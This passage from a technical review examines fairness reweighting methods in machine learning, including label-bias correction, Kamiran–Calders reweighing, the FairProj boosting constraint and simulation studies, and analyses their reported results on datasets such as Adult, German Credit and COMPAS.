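Both remedies depend on equal true base rates. Reweighting uses group 1's base rate as the target for group 0, which would be the wrong target if the groups' true base rates differed. The equal opportunity constraint works only if the best classifier has the same true positive rate in both groups, and in this model that rate depends on the share of people it accepts. With δ = 0.25, the rate is 0.56 if the classifier accepts 30% of a group and 0.82 if it accepts 60%. If the best classifier accepted such different shares of the two groups, a constraint requiring equal rates would exclude it.

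Blum and Stangl accept that the assumption may not be realistic everywhere. They defend it for cases such as crimes that groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest one group far more often.

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested the theory on simulated data with missing positives. They trained a seven-parameter logistic regression model under an equalized odds constraint and measured how often its decisions matched those of the best classifier. Averaged over different amounts of missing data, agreement was 84% with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 examples, ordinary training did better than constrained training when at most 20% of the smaller group's positives were missing. When the base rates were 0.5 in the smaller group and 0.8 in the larger one, agreement in the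 smaller group fell to 42%, even with 30,000 examples.

In Blum and Stangl's model, the equal-opportunity weight constraint can produce the right classifier, though it isn't designed to restore a base rate. In the example with 120 strong candidates in group 0, the exact KL projection sets thresholds of 0.634 and 0.366, so the classifier accepts the strong candidates in both groups. But if group 0 had 40 people instead of 400, with the same shares of strong candidates and recorded positives, it would have 8 recorded positives to group 1's 240. The projection would then raise group 1's threshold to 0.85, and the classifier would reject everyone in group 1, even though that group's records are accurate. The factor that Blum and Stangl use would still be 8/3, because it depends on base rates, not group sizes.

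### Missing people and wrong labels in real datasets

A group can also be under-represented without any change in its base rate, if its positives and negatives are equally likely to be missing. This seems to matter much less than wrong labels. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the two problems by either removing the disadvantaged group from the training data or changing some of its positive labels to negative, then testing the classifiers on unaltered data. They used logistic regression for tabular data and neural networks for images, without group membership as an input. The table shows the average difference in true positive rates over ten runs.

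| Dataset and attribute | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German Credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
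| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing a group increased the gap significantly on only two of the eight rows, and on Adult with marital status it reduced the gap. Relabelling 20% of the positives increased the gap significantly on four rows. With these wrong labels in the data, the gap was smaller on six of the eight rows if the disadvantaged group was absent, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Adding people from a group, or increasing the weight of the whole group, can therefore widen the gap if their labels are poor. Blum and Stangl's method is safer in this respect because it increases the weight of only the group's positives.

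The harm from wrong labels also depends on how well the features reveal group membership. On Adult, Crime and the chest X-rays, a model could predict the group from the other features very accurately, and these datasets had the largest gaps when all positives were relabelled. On COMPAS and Folktables, where the features revealed much less, the gaps did not increase significantly. Jones and Glocker report the same pattern in medical images. They relabelled 25% of one group's positives as negatives in eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, and found no significant loss of accuracy where the images revealed the group only weakly. Their explanation is that a model that can tell the groups apart learns a separate, wrong rule for the mislabelled group, while one that can't has to use the same rule for both, so the other group's correct labels outweigh the wrong ones.

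A similar explanation may apply to the balance between groups. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained existing image and text models on datasets in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. On one set of chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the added data contained only older patients or none. On a set of skin images, accuracy for one source of images was almost 10% lower if training had included none from that source. They found that balance mattered more when the original model represented the groups differently. Neither a group's scarcity in the original training data nor its low initial accuracy consistently predicted the effect.

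Balancing can also target the wrong attribute. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than the other. Resampling the data by sex did not help, so researchers suspected that sex differences were not the cause.

### When the link between group and label is spurious

Kamiran–Calders reweighing, also called joint balancing, is best suited to a spurious link because it removes the link from the weighted data. Schrouff and colleagues used causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, to study when this also stops a classifier from relying on the link.

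Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies animals in photographs. If most training photos of polar bears show snow, the classifier may use the snow to recognise the bear, and then fail on a bear standing on grass. The label is the animal, and the background is treated as the group. They divide the features into those that relate only to the label, such as the animal's shape, those that relate only to the group, such as the snow, and "entangled" features that relate to both. Fur colour is entangled if it depends on both the species and where the animal lives.

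They prove that balancing works if the original data meet two conditions:

- Among examples from the same group, the group-related and entangled features are independent of the label and the label-related features.
- Among examples with the same label, the label-related features are independent of the group.

The best classifier for the balanced data then uses only the label-related features. Its average loss stays the same if the link between group and label later strengthens, weakens or reverses. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the result assumes that training finds the best classifier.

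The conditions usually hold when the label causes the features and the link to the group is purely spurious. For example, an animal's species determines its shape, and a disease produces signs on an X-ray. The conditions usually fail when the features cause the label, as when the text of a review leads readers to vote it helpful. If a hidden factor affects both the votes and the group, then text quality is related to the group among reviews with the same vote. This is because poor reviews that were voted helpful are more likely than good ones to have been favored by the hidden factor.

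In an appendix, Schrouff and colleagues give sufficient conditions for demographic parity and equalized odds. Both sets of conditions require the label-related features to be independent of the group among examples with the same label. A classifier that uses only these features then satisfies both criteria on the balanced data. It already satisfied equalized odds before balancing, so balancing adds only demographic parity, which generally does not carry over to a population with unequal base rates.

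### Experiments with digits, reviews and faces

Schrouff and colleagues tested these ideas in 2024 by adding artificial groups to existing datasets. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the label was whether the digit was 5 or higher, and the colour of a patch of noise at the top of the image marked the group. In the original training set, 95% of the low digits had red noise and 90% of the high digits had blue noise. For Amazon reviews, the label was whether readers had found the review helpful, and an odd ending on common words such as "the" and "my" marked the group. For CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, the task was to detect blond hair, which has a real link to sex in this dataset, where about half of the women but only about 7% of the men are blond.

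The equalized odds gap in the table is the average of two differences between groups, one in the average score of positives and one in the average score of negatives. Except where noted, the test data had no link between group and label.

| Task | Training data | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour linked to the label | Original | 0.539 | 0.717 | 0.380 |
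| Digits, colour linked to the label | Balanced | 0.018 | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Digits with a second linked factor | Balanced | 0.094 | 0.647 | 0.555 |
| Digits with entangled colour | Balanced | 0.554 | 0.672 | 0.000 |
| Reviews | Labels balanced only | 0.542 | 0.558 | 0.092 |
| Reviews | Balanced | 0.060 | 0.583 | 0.399 |
| Faces | Original | 0.243 | 0.791 | 0.314 |
| Faces | Balanced | 0.125 | 0.839 | 0.674 |

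On the simple digits task, which meets the conditions, balancing almost eliminated the gap and greatly improved accuracy. The researchers could no longer recover the colour from the network's internal representation, so the network had apparently stopped encoding it.

When the position of a green cross was also linked to the label, balancing the colours did not remove that link. The network relied on the cross, and its accuracy fell from 0.769 on data like its training set to 0.647 on data where the cross was uninformative.

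The entangled task shows how balanced data can still produce a large gap. The noise was blue if the digit was high, the image belonged to group 1, or both. After balancing, the four combinations of group and label are equally common, and three of them have blue noise. Two of those three have high digits, so a classifier that looks only at the colour gives every blue image a 2/3 probability of being a high digit and every red image a probability of 0. It therefore accepts every image in group 1, because all of them are blue, but only the high digits in group 0. Its true positive rate is 1 in both groups, so the equal opportunity gap is zero, but its false positive rate is 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 0.

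In the test images, the colour depended only on the group, so high digits in group 0 were red for the first time. A network that had learned to classify every red digit as low would get all of these wrong, which probably explains the worst-group accuracy of zero.

On the reviews, balancing made the predictions fairer but less accurate. Accuracy on data like the training set was 0.574 with joint balancing, compared with 0.658 when only the labels were balanced. This fits the theory, because the text influences the votes and the conditions do not hold.

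On the faces, balancing halved the equalized odds gap and more than doubled worst-group accuracy, but average accuracy still exceeded worst-group accuracy by 0.165. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos, raised worst-group accuracy to 0.726 but reduced the equalized odds gap only to 0.111. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that other attributes are also linked to hair colour, but they could not confirm this directly because they found no other strong link in the balanced data.

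### Why balancing can undermine a fairness penalty

A developer who still finds a gap after balancing may add a fairness penalty to the training loss. For the reviews task, the recommended penalty makes the predictions independent of the group. This is reasonable in the original data, because text quality is unrelated to the odd word endings. Balancing makes the two related, so the penalty then pushes the model to ignore quality.

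An invented example with 400 reviews shows how this happens. Half are well written and, independently, half have the odd endings, so each of the four combinations has 100 reviews. A hidden factor makes reviews with the endings more likely to get a helpful vote.

| Reviews | Helpful | Not helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Well written, odd endings | 100 | 0 |
| Poorly written, odd endings | 50 | 50 |
| Well written, normal endings | 50 | 50 |
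| Poorly written, normal endings | 0 | 100 |

Readers found 75% of the reviews with odd endings helpful, and 25% of those with normal endings. Joint balancing gives a weight of 2/3 to helpful reviews with odd endings and unhelpful reviews with normal ones, and a weight of 2 to the rest. After balancing, well-written reviews make up 67 of the total weight of 200 among reviews with odd endings, and 133 of 200 among those with normal endings. Good writing was equally common in both groups before balancing, but is now twice as common among reviews with normal endings. A model that judges reviews only by their writing would therefore be penalized on the balanced data but not on the original data.

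Schrouff and colleagues found this conflict in their experiment with the reviews. On the original data, medium to strong penalties kept the model's accuracy steady when the link between endings and votes changed. On the balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy less steady, and accuracy was also lower overall.

A different penalty suits tasks in which the label causes the features. It requires predictions to be independent of the group among examples with the same label, and balancing does not interfere with it. Adding this penalty after balancing greatly improved worst-group accuracy on the digits with entangled colour. But on the digits with the green cross, it reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because it left the network relying on the cross alone.

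## What happened when the constraint was tested in boosting?

Asiaee and Aryan tested the equal-opportunity weight constraint in boosting, where the training weights change each round. Their method, FairProj, applies the KL projection to those weights in every round. It greatly reduced the equal opportunity gap on the Adult dataset, but it also trained for at most a tenth as many rounds as ordinary boosting, so the constraint may not be the only cause.

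### Ordinary boosting

Boosting combines many crude rules into one accurate classifier. The rules come from a weak learner, a method that only has to do slightly better than guessing. According to Kun (2015), Michael Kearns asked in 1988 whether any weak learner could be turned into a strong one, and Robert Schapire proved two years later that it could. Schapire and Yoav Freund then developed AdaBoost, which *Explaining AdaBoost* describes as the first practical boosting algorithm.

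A common weak learner is the decision stump, a tree with a single split, such as "predict high income if the person has at least 13 years of education". A stump's edge is γ = ½ − ε, where ε in this section is the stump's weighted error, not the slack of the constraint. A stump that misclassifies examples with 40% of the total weight has an edge of 0.10, and a coin toss has an edge of zero.

The formulas are shorter if labels and predictions are 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. AdaBoost starts with equal weights q and repeats four steps:

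1. Train a stump h on the weights q.
2. Compute its weighted error ε.
3. Give it the coefficient α = ½ log((1 − ε)/ε), which is larger for more accurate stumps.
4. Multiply the weight of each misclassified example by e^α and that of every other example by e^(−α), then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

The final classifier adds up the stumps' predictions, each multiplied by its coefficient, and predicts positive if the total score f is above zero. At any stage, the weight of example i is proportional to exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)), so the largest weights go to the people the current classifier gets most badly wrong. After each update, the stump AdaBoost just added has a weighted error of exactly ½, which is no better than chance, so AdaBoost has to choose a different stump in the next round.

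Hsu, in *AdaBoost*, gives a short proof that the training error must fall if the edges stay positive. Define the exponential loss as L(f) = Σ exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)). Every mistake adds at least 1 to this sum, so the share of mistakes among n training examples is at most L(f)/n. Each round multiplies the loss by

(1 − ε)e^(−α) + εe^α = 2√(ε(1 − ε)) = √(1 − 4γ²) ≤ exp(−2γ²)

The loss is n before the first round, so after T rounds

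training error ≤ exp(−2 Σ γₜ²)

Kun ran AdaBoost with stumps on Adult for 20 rounds. The first stump had an error of 0.199, but the edges soon shrank, and from the sixth round on, the weighted errors were between 0.43 and 0.51. With these edges, the bound on the training error is about 0.60. The actual training error was 0.153, so the bound held but was very loose. The test error was 0.152, and Kun found that 100 rounds did not improve the result by much.

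### What FairProj changes

FairProj keeps two sets of weights in each round:

1. Compute the ordinary boosting weights q from the current score f.
2. Project q onto the constraint to get the weights w.
3. Train a stump on w.
4. Measure the stump's error under q, and set its coefficient α from that error.
5. Stop if the error under q is ½ or more. Otherwise add the stump to the classifier and start the next round.

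The coefficient has to come from q because the proof above multiplies the loss by a sum weighted by q. A coefficient based on w could be too large and increase the loss. So FairProj uses the balanced weights w to choose which stump to add and the unbalanced weights q to set that stump's coefficient.

Asiaee and Aryan list this as one of three reasons why balanced weights do not guarantee a fair classifier here. The other two are that the stump minimises weighted error, not the difference between the groups' error rates, and that the final predictions depend nonlinearly on the whole sequence of rounds.

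### How much edge the projection can cost

A stump trained on w may be less useful under q. Write γ(w) and γ(q) for its edges under the two sets of weights. The difference between them comes only from the examples that the stump gets wrong:

γ(w) − γ(q) = ε(q) − ε(w) = Σ (qᵢ − wᵢ) over the mistakes

This sum is largest if the stump errs on exactly those examples whose weight the projection reduced. It then equals the total variation distance, the share of weight that the projection moved. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL(w‖q)/2), so

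γ(q) ≥ γ(w) − δ, where δ = √(KL(w‖q)/2)

Asiaee and Aryan call δ the "fairness cost". Putting the inequality into the AdaBoost proof gives their main theorem. If γₜ(w) is greater than δₜ in every round, then

training error ≤ exp(−2 Σ (γₜ(w) − δₜ)²)

The condition is necessary because squaring removes the sign. Without it, an edge of 0.1 and a δ of 0.5 would make the formula imply faster progress than with no projection.

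The theorem concerns training error and implies nothing about the gap between groups. The groups enter only through δ, which measures how far the weights moved, not whether the move helped anyone. The theorem would also hold if the constraint balanced arbitrary groups, such as people born on odd and even dates.

The example of the 1,000 people sorted into strong and weak candidates shows how the rounds work. Suppose a stump can accept only the strong candidates, accept only the weak ones, or give everyone the same answer. Suppose also that FairProj projects to exact equality (a slack of zero).

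| Round | Stump chosen under w | γ(w) | γ(q) | δ | Guaranteed γ(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept the strong | 0.248 | 0.240 | 0.148 | 0.100 |
| 2 | Reject everybody | 0.143 | 0.109 | 0.164 | −0.021 |
| 3 | Reject everybody | 0.036 | 0.000 | 0.186 | −0.150 |

The theorem's condition holds in the first round and fails in every later round, but the actual loss of edge never exceeds 0.036.

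In the third round, FairProj picks the same stump as in the second, which rejects everybody. The projection has lowered the total weight on positives, so this stump still does slightly better than guessing under w. Under q its error is exactly ½, so FairProj stops after two rounds. AdaBoost would choose the same first two stumps and then add a third, which accepts the weak candidates and has an edge of 0.034 under q. In this small example, the projection ends training sooner but changes no decision.

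### The theorem on Adult

Asiaee and Aryan checked their analysis on Adult with a slack of 0.25, where FairProj stopped after 10 rounds. The projection reduced the average edge by 0.002, from 0.133 under w to 0.131 under q, while the average δ, the loss the inequality allows, was 0.326. The inequality held in all ten rounds, but with these averages it guarantees only that γ(q) is at least −0.193, which allows a stump much worse than guessing.

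The theorem does not apply to this run. It requires the edge to be greater than δ in every round, but the average edge was less than half the average δ. At a δ of 0.326, a stump needs a weighted error below 0.174 to meet the condition, and even the first and best stump in Kun's run had an error of 0.199. At a slack of 0.15, the average δ was 0.477, which would require a weighted error below 0.023.

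The exponential loss fell in every round until FairProj stopped, as Asiaee and Aryan predicted. But this follows from the ordinary AdaBoost proof, which only requires a positive edge under q. With an average edge of 0.131 over ten rounds, that proof guarantees only that the training error is at most 0.71, well above the error of about 0.24 from predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000.

The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than the theorem. Stumps trained on the projected weights remained useful for ordinary boosting for a while, and they worked much better than the theory can explain.

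### Results on three datasets

Asiaee and Aryan compared FairProj with AdaBoost, with AdaBoost using Kamiran–Calders reweighing, and with exponentiated gradient, a method that constrains the predictions themselves. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten random splits into training and test data.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
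| **Adult, by sex** | | | |
| AdaBoost | 0.854 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.033 | 100 |
| Kamiran–Calders reweighing | 0.853 ± 0.004 | 0.115 ± 0.034 | 100 |
| FairProj, slack 0.25 | 0.811 ± 0.002 | 0.043 ± 0.030 | 10.0 |
| FairProj, slack 0.10 | 0.804 ± 0.002 | 0.029 ± 0.014 | 4.8 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.761 ± 0.000 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | – |
| **German Credit, by sex** | | | |
| AdaBoost | 0.745 ± 0.026 | 0.097 ± 0.049 | 100 |
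| Kamiran–Calders reweighing | 0.749 ± 0.025 | 0.057 ± 0.031 | 100 |
| FairProj, slack 0.25 | 0.733 ± 0.018 | 0.046 ± 0.042 | 25.7 |
| FairProj, slack 0.10 | 0.735 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.047 | 17.4 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.700 ± 0.000 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | – |
| **COMPAS, by race** | | | |
| AdaBoost | 0.669 ± 0.009 | 0.188 ± 0.044 | 100 |
| Kamiran–Calders reweighing | 0.662 ± 0.010 | 0.179 ± 0.047 | 100 |
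| FairProj, slack 0.25 | 0.669 ± 0.009 | 0.188 ± 0.044 | 100 |
| FairProj, slack 0.10 | 0.660 ± 0.011 | 0.169 ± 0.046 | 17.3 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.586 ± 0.017 | 0.050 ± 0.038 | – |

On the Adult dataset, FairProj cut the gap by more than three quarters but lowered accuracy by four to five percentage points, about half of AdaBoost's advantage over predicting low income for everyone. Reweighing cut the gap by over a third with almost no loss of accuracy.

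On German Credit, the tighter constraint gave a larger gap than the looser one. Reweighing did about as well as either constraint and was slightly more accurate. On COMPAS, a slack of 0.25 changed nothing, and a slack of 0.10 reduced the gap by 0.019, less than half the standard deviation between splits.

Asiaee and Aryan also tested the demographic parity version of the constraint. On Adult and German Credit, it could reduce the demographic parity gap relative to AdaBoost, but the largest reductions required smaller slacks than in the equal-opportunity version. Reweighing was often competitive, which they attributed to its acting directly on the combinations of group and label.

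### Did the constraint close the gap, or did shorter training?

On Adult, FairProj's classifiers had about 10 stumps at a slack of 0.25 and about 5 at a slack of 0.10, while AdaBoost's had 100. Asiaee and Aryan do not report results for AdaBoost stopped equally early, so their results cannot separate the effect of balanced weights from the effect of a shorter run.

The length of training can strongly affect fairness. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of model on the same three datasets, with 1,000 random settings per model and dataset, and measured which settings most affected the demographic parity gap. For XGBoost, a popular boosting program, it was either the number of rounds or the strength of a penalty that keeps the model simple. They suspect that simpler models are less able to tell the groups apart. At the extreme, a model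 that gives everyone the same prediction satisfies every common fairness criterion. Choosing settings carefully can reduce unfairness without any constraint on the weights. In one of their examples, it reduced the unfairness of a random forest that predicts reoffending from 0.13 to 0.04 and lowered its accuracy by 0.02.

Two studies of other fair boosting methods also show that short runs behave differently from long ones. *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams* (2021) varied the number of weak learners in a method for data that arrive continuously. With one weak learner, the method predicted poorly but had little unfairness. Using ten instead raised balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) by 5% on Adult. This evidence is only suggestive, because the method's own fairness correction may have kept unfairness low regardless of the number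 of learners. *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (2022) tracked AdaFair over 500 rounds. On Adult, its error and fairness fluctuated for the first 100 rounds before settling, and the paper concludes that AdaFair needs at least that many for good results. A gap measured after 5 or 10 rounds may therefore depend on exactly when training stopped.

On COMPAS, FairProj stopped after about 17 rounds at a slack of 0.10 and the gap hardly changed, which is evidence against short training as a complete explanation. Accuracy on Adult is also evidence against it. Kun's AdaBoost classifier reached a test accuracy of 0.848 after 20 rounds, so a short run need not be much less accurate than a long one, and something besides length probably lowered FairProj's accuracy to 0.811. However, the two experiments prepared the data differently, and Kun did not measure the gap between men and women.

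The gap can also close because the classifier finds fewer positives in both groups. The main table of Asiaee and Aryan gives the difference between the true positive rates but not the rates themselves. A classifier could reach an accuracy of 0.804 on Adult by identifying fewer than a fifth of high earners and never mistaking a low earner for one, or by finding many more high earners and making more false positives. On another census dataset, *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* compared AdaFair with an earlier reweighting method. Both reduced a measure of unequal error rates to 2%, but AdaFair found more than 65% of the positives in each group, while the earlier method found fewer than 20%.

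The size of δ offers a clue about which of these happened on Adult. A slack of 0.40 never had any effect there, so under ordinary AdaBoost the total weights of high-earning men and high-earning women never differed by more than 0.40. At a slack of 0.25, the average δ of 0.326 corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.21. Let D be the difference between the two totals under q. For a given D, the divergence is largest if high-earning women have no weight at all, and it then equals

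0.25 log(0.25/D) + 0.75 log(0.75/(1 − D))

This reaches 0.21 only when D is about 0.57. So in at least one round, high-earning men almost certainly had at least 57% of the boosting weight, although they are about 21% of the people in the data.

With so much weight on these men, the classifier was probably rejecting many of them at that point. AdaBoost trains on q, so it would next choose a stump that accepts more of them. FairProj trains on w, in which the projection has reduced these men's weight again, so its next stump may not correct the mistake. This inference is drawn from published averages and applies to the weights during training, not directly to the final test results. But it suggests that the gap on Adult closed at least partly because the true positive rate for men fell.

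Asiaee and Aryan could easily settle both questions by stopping AdaBoost after 5 and 10 rounds on the same splits and reporting each group's true positive rate for every method.

### A baseline that probably gave everyone the same answer

The baseline, exponentiated gradient, had a gap of exactly zero on Adult and German Credit but much lower accuracy. Judging by the numbers, it probably made the same prediction for everybody, which would explain both results. Asiaee and Aryan give a less simple explanation, attributing the lower accuracy to constraining the classifier directly.

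*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) explains that such constant classifiers always have an equal opportunity gap of zero, and that their accuracy is the share of people who have the predicted label. According to *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), 75.7% of the people in its version of Adult have the negative label, and 70% of those in German Credit have the positive one. The baseline's accuracies on the two datasets were 0.761 and 0.700. The share in Adult varies slightly with how researchers clean the data, and Perrone and colleagues put the accuracy of always predicting the majority class at about 0.763.

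The standard deviations support the same conclusion. AdaBoost's accuracy on German Credit had a standard deviation of 0.026 across splits, as expected with small test sets. The baseline's accuracy did not vary, to three decimal places, on either dataset. A constant classifier would produce this result if every split had the same proportions of the two labels.

*Software Engineering for Fairness* (2019) lists high income and good credit as the favourable labels in these datasets. With that coding, the baseline would have predicted low income for everyone in Adult, giving both groups a true positive rate of 0, and good credit for everyone in German Credit, giving both a rate of 1. On COMPAS, its accuracy of 58.6% was above the majority share of 54.4% and its gap was not zero, so it must have learned more than to predict the majority label.

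A constraint on predictions doesn't normally require such a crude solution. Asiaee and Aryan gave the baseline a slack of 0.05. FairProj's classifiers on Adult had an average gap of 0.043 and an accuracy of 0.811, so if the baseline could choose from similar classifiers, it missed a much better one. Perrone and colleagues found a similar failure on Adult, where a random search for accurate settings under a demographic parity limit found only models as accurate as the constant one. The two rows are therefore weak evidence of how much constraining predictions reduces accuracy, and they make FairProj's trade-off look better than a working baseline might have.

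### How precise are the measured gaps?

A small test set may contain few positives from one of the groups, which makes the measured gap imprecise. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two rates. For the equal opportunity gap it is

SE = √(TPR₁(1 − TPR₁)/m₁ + TPR₀(1 − TPR₀)/m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of positives from each group in the test data.

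The German Credit dataset covers 1,000 people. Suppose that a test set contains 300 of them, including 150 men and 60 women with good credit, and that the classifier's true positive rate is 0.85 for both sexes. The difference between the two measured rates then has a standard error of 0.055. Because the reported gap is the absolute value of this difference, it would average about 0.04 even though the true gap is zero. FairProj's gap at a slack of 0.25 was 0.046, which is about the same. The increase to 0.063 at the tighter slack could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that tightening the constraint does harm.

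Even AdaBoost's gap of 0.097 would not be statistically distinguishable from zero on a single test set of this size, because a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.11 in each direction. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls this situation, where the uncertainty is greater than the disparity, the resolution limit. It proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain, which would be zero for a gap like this one. The paper also cites research in which uncertainty reversed the ranking of methods and resampling the data changed conclusions about fairness.

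Averaging over ten splits reduces the noise less than ten independent experiments would, because the splits reuse the same 1,000 people. Even if a classifier could be tested on the entire dataset, with 500 men and 200 women with good credit, the standard error would still be 0.03. But if every method was tested on the same splits, part of the noise affects them all alike, so the differences between methods are more reliable than the separate standard deviations suggest. Asiaee and Aryan could show this by reporting the difference between FairProj and AdaBoost on each split.

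Adult is large enough to support firmer conclusions. A test set with 30% of its people would have roughly 3,000 high-earning men and 550 high-earning women, and the standard error would be about 0.02. The fall from 0.185 to 0.043 is too large to be due to chance, but the further fall to 0.029 could easily be, so there is little evidence that the tighter slack made the classifier any fairer.

### Why COMPAS hardly changed

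Asiaee and Aryan suggest that the result on COMPAS was weak because its groups are closer in size and base rate than those in the other datasets. The positives' total weights are therefore already similar across groups, and the projection changes them less. The results at a slack of 0.25 support this, since FairProj trained for the full 100 rounds and matched AdaBoost on both measures. AdaBoost's gap was as large on COMPAS as on Adult, but the constraint depends on the total weights, not the gap.

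Asiaee and Aryan also suggest that the features that predict reoffending may be more closely tied to race than the features that predict income are to sex. They did not test this, and measurements by Ceccon and colleagues give some reason to doubt it, because the features in Adult revealed group membership much better than those in COMPAS. Balanced weights may therefore have had less effect on COMPAS because its features gave the stumps fewer ways to separate the groups, which is nearly the opposite of what Asiaee and Aryan suggest.

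## What do tests of other balancing weights show?

FairProj changes both the weights and the length of training, so its effect on the gap is hard to attribute to either. Most other balancing methods fix the weights before training, so a researcher can train the same model with and without them and attribute any systematic difference to the weights. Researchers have tested Kamiran–Calders reweighing the most, which makes group and label independent in the weighted data. It usually narrows the gap in true positive rates, but often partly by making the classifier miss more positives in the group that had the higher rate.

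### Simulated data with accurate labels

It is rarely possible to tell from real data whether a group's recorded base rate is correct, so Ionescu and colleagues simulated people whose true probabilities they knew. Each dataset had 10,000 people in two groups, A and B. They used a logistic formula to calculate each person's probability of being positive, for example of having an illness, from three features and group membership. The features had the same distribution in both groups, so the groups differed only by a fixed amount that the formula added to the log-odds of everyone in group A.

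The simulations covered six conditions. Group A contained 20% or 50% of the people, and its members' log-odds were 0.7 lower than, equal to, or 0.7 higher than those of similar people in group B. Group B's base rate was always about 10%, which made group A's about 7%, 10% or 13.5%. For each condition, Ionescu and colleagues generated 3,000 datasets. They trained six kinds of classifier on 70% of each dataset, with and without reweighing, and tested them on the rest. The classifiers had group membership as an input and used a threshold of 0.5.

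When the base rates were equal, reweighing made almost no difference. When they differed, it narrowed the gap in false negative rates (FNR) for logistic regression but raised the FNR of the group with the higher base rate. The table gives the results for the two conditions in which group A was small and the base rates differed. Gaps and changes are in percentage points.

| Base rate of small group A | FNR gap before | FNR gap after | Change in A's FNR | Change in B's FNR | Share of the narrowing due to the rise |
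|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% (higher than B's) | 10.3 | 2.1 | +6.1 | −2.1 | 74% |
| 7% (lower than B's) | 15.8 | 2.6 | −11.2 | +2.0 | 15% |

The last column divides the rise in one group's FNR by the total reduction in the gap. With equal-sized groups, this share was 42%.

In the top row, the classifier missed 30.7% of the positives in group A and about 41% of those in group B before reweighing. Afterward, it missed 36.8% and about 39%. Most of the apparent gain in fairness came from the higher miss rate in group A, which meant about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of that group.

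In a population of 10,000 people, the top row corresponds to about 16 more missed cases in group A and 17 fewer in group B. The bottom row corresponds to about 16 fewer in group A and 16 more in group B. Group size matters so much because reweighing moves about the same number of missed cases from one group to the other in both conditions, so the harm per person is much greater when the added cases are in a group of 2,000 than in a group of 8,000.

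### How the weights shift the log-odds

The harm to each group follows from the log-odds formula for Kamiran–Calders weights, which sets a group's shift to the log-odds of the overall base rate minus the log-odds of its own. If group A has 20% of the people and a base rate of 13.5%, and the overall base rate is 10.7%, the shift is −0.26 for group A and +0.08 for group B. If the groups were the same size, group A's shift would be only −0.16.

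This shift also explains why the harm does not show up in accuracy. Lowering everyone's log-odds by 0.26 has the same effect as raising group A's threshold from 0.5 to 0.565. The people who lose their positive prediction have probabilities between those two values, so only slightly more than half of them are truly positive. The published rates are consistent with this. Positive predictions in group A fell by about 154 per 10,000 members, of which 82 were correct and 72 were false alarms.

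Reweighing therefore added only about 10 mistakes per 10,000 members of group A, which lowered the group's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Overall accuracy changed by less than that for every classifier in every condition. A developer who checked each group's accuracy separately could still overlook the 82 missed cases, because false alarms fell by nearly as much.

Ionescu and colleagues describe reweighing as an intervention for demographic parity, but it closed only about half the gap in positive predictions. The gap fell from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points when group A had the higher base rate, and from 3.8 to 1.7 when group A had the lower one. The same formula explains why. The weights remove the difference between the groups' base rates, which is 0.34 in log-odds when group A's rate is 13.5%. But people with the same features in different groups differ by 0.7, so a difference of about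 0.36 between them remains after reweighing. The difference in base rates is smaller than 0.7 because the features already make most outcomes nearly certain, so adding 0.7 to someone's log-odds often barely changes their probability.

### Six classifiers, one reversal

The formula is not exact for the other five classifiers, but they showed much the same pattern. The table shows the change in FNR, in percentage points.

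| Classifier | Small group, higher base rate | Large group, higher base rate | Small group, lower base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +6.1 | +2.0 | −11.2 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty | +6.2 | +2.1 | −11.5 |
| Small neural network | +5.8 | +1.9 | −10.9 |
| Random forest | +5.0 | +1.4 | −7.5 |
| Decision tree | +4.5 | +2.3 | −4.3 |
| Gradient boosting | +3.9 | +1.4 | −5.4 |

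With the weights, every classifier missed more positives in the group with the higher base rate, and the increase was always larger when that group was small. The choice of classifier had less effect on this increase than on how much the false negative rate fell in the group with the lower base rate. When the group with the lower base rate was small, logistic regression reduced its false negative rate by more than twice as much as the decision tree or gradient boosting did.

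When the small group had the higher base rate, reweighing changed the decision tree's FNR gap from 0.3 percentage points to 4.3 points in the opposite direction. Nearly all of that change came from a 4.5-point rise in the small group's FNR, while the large group's FNR hardly moved.
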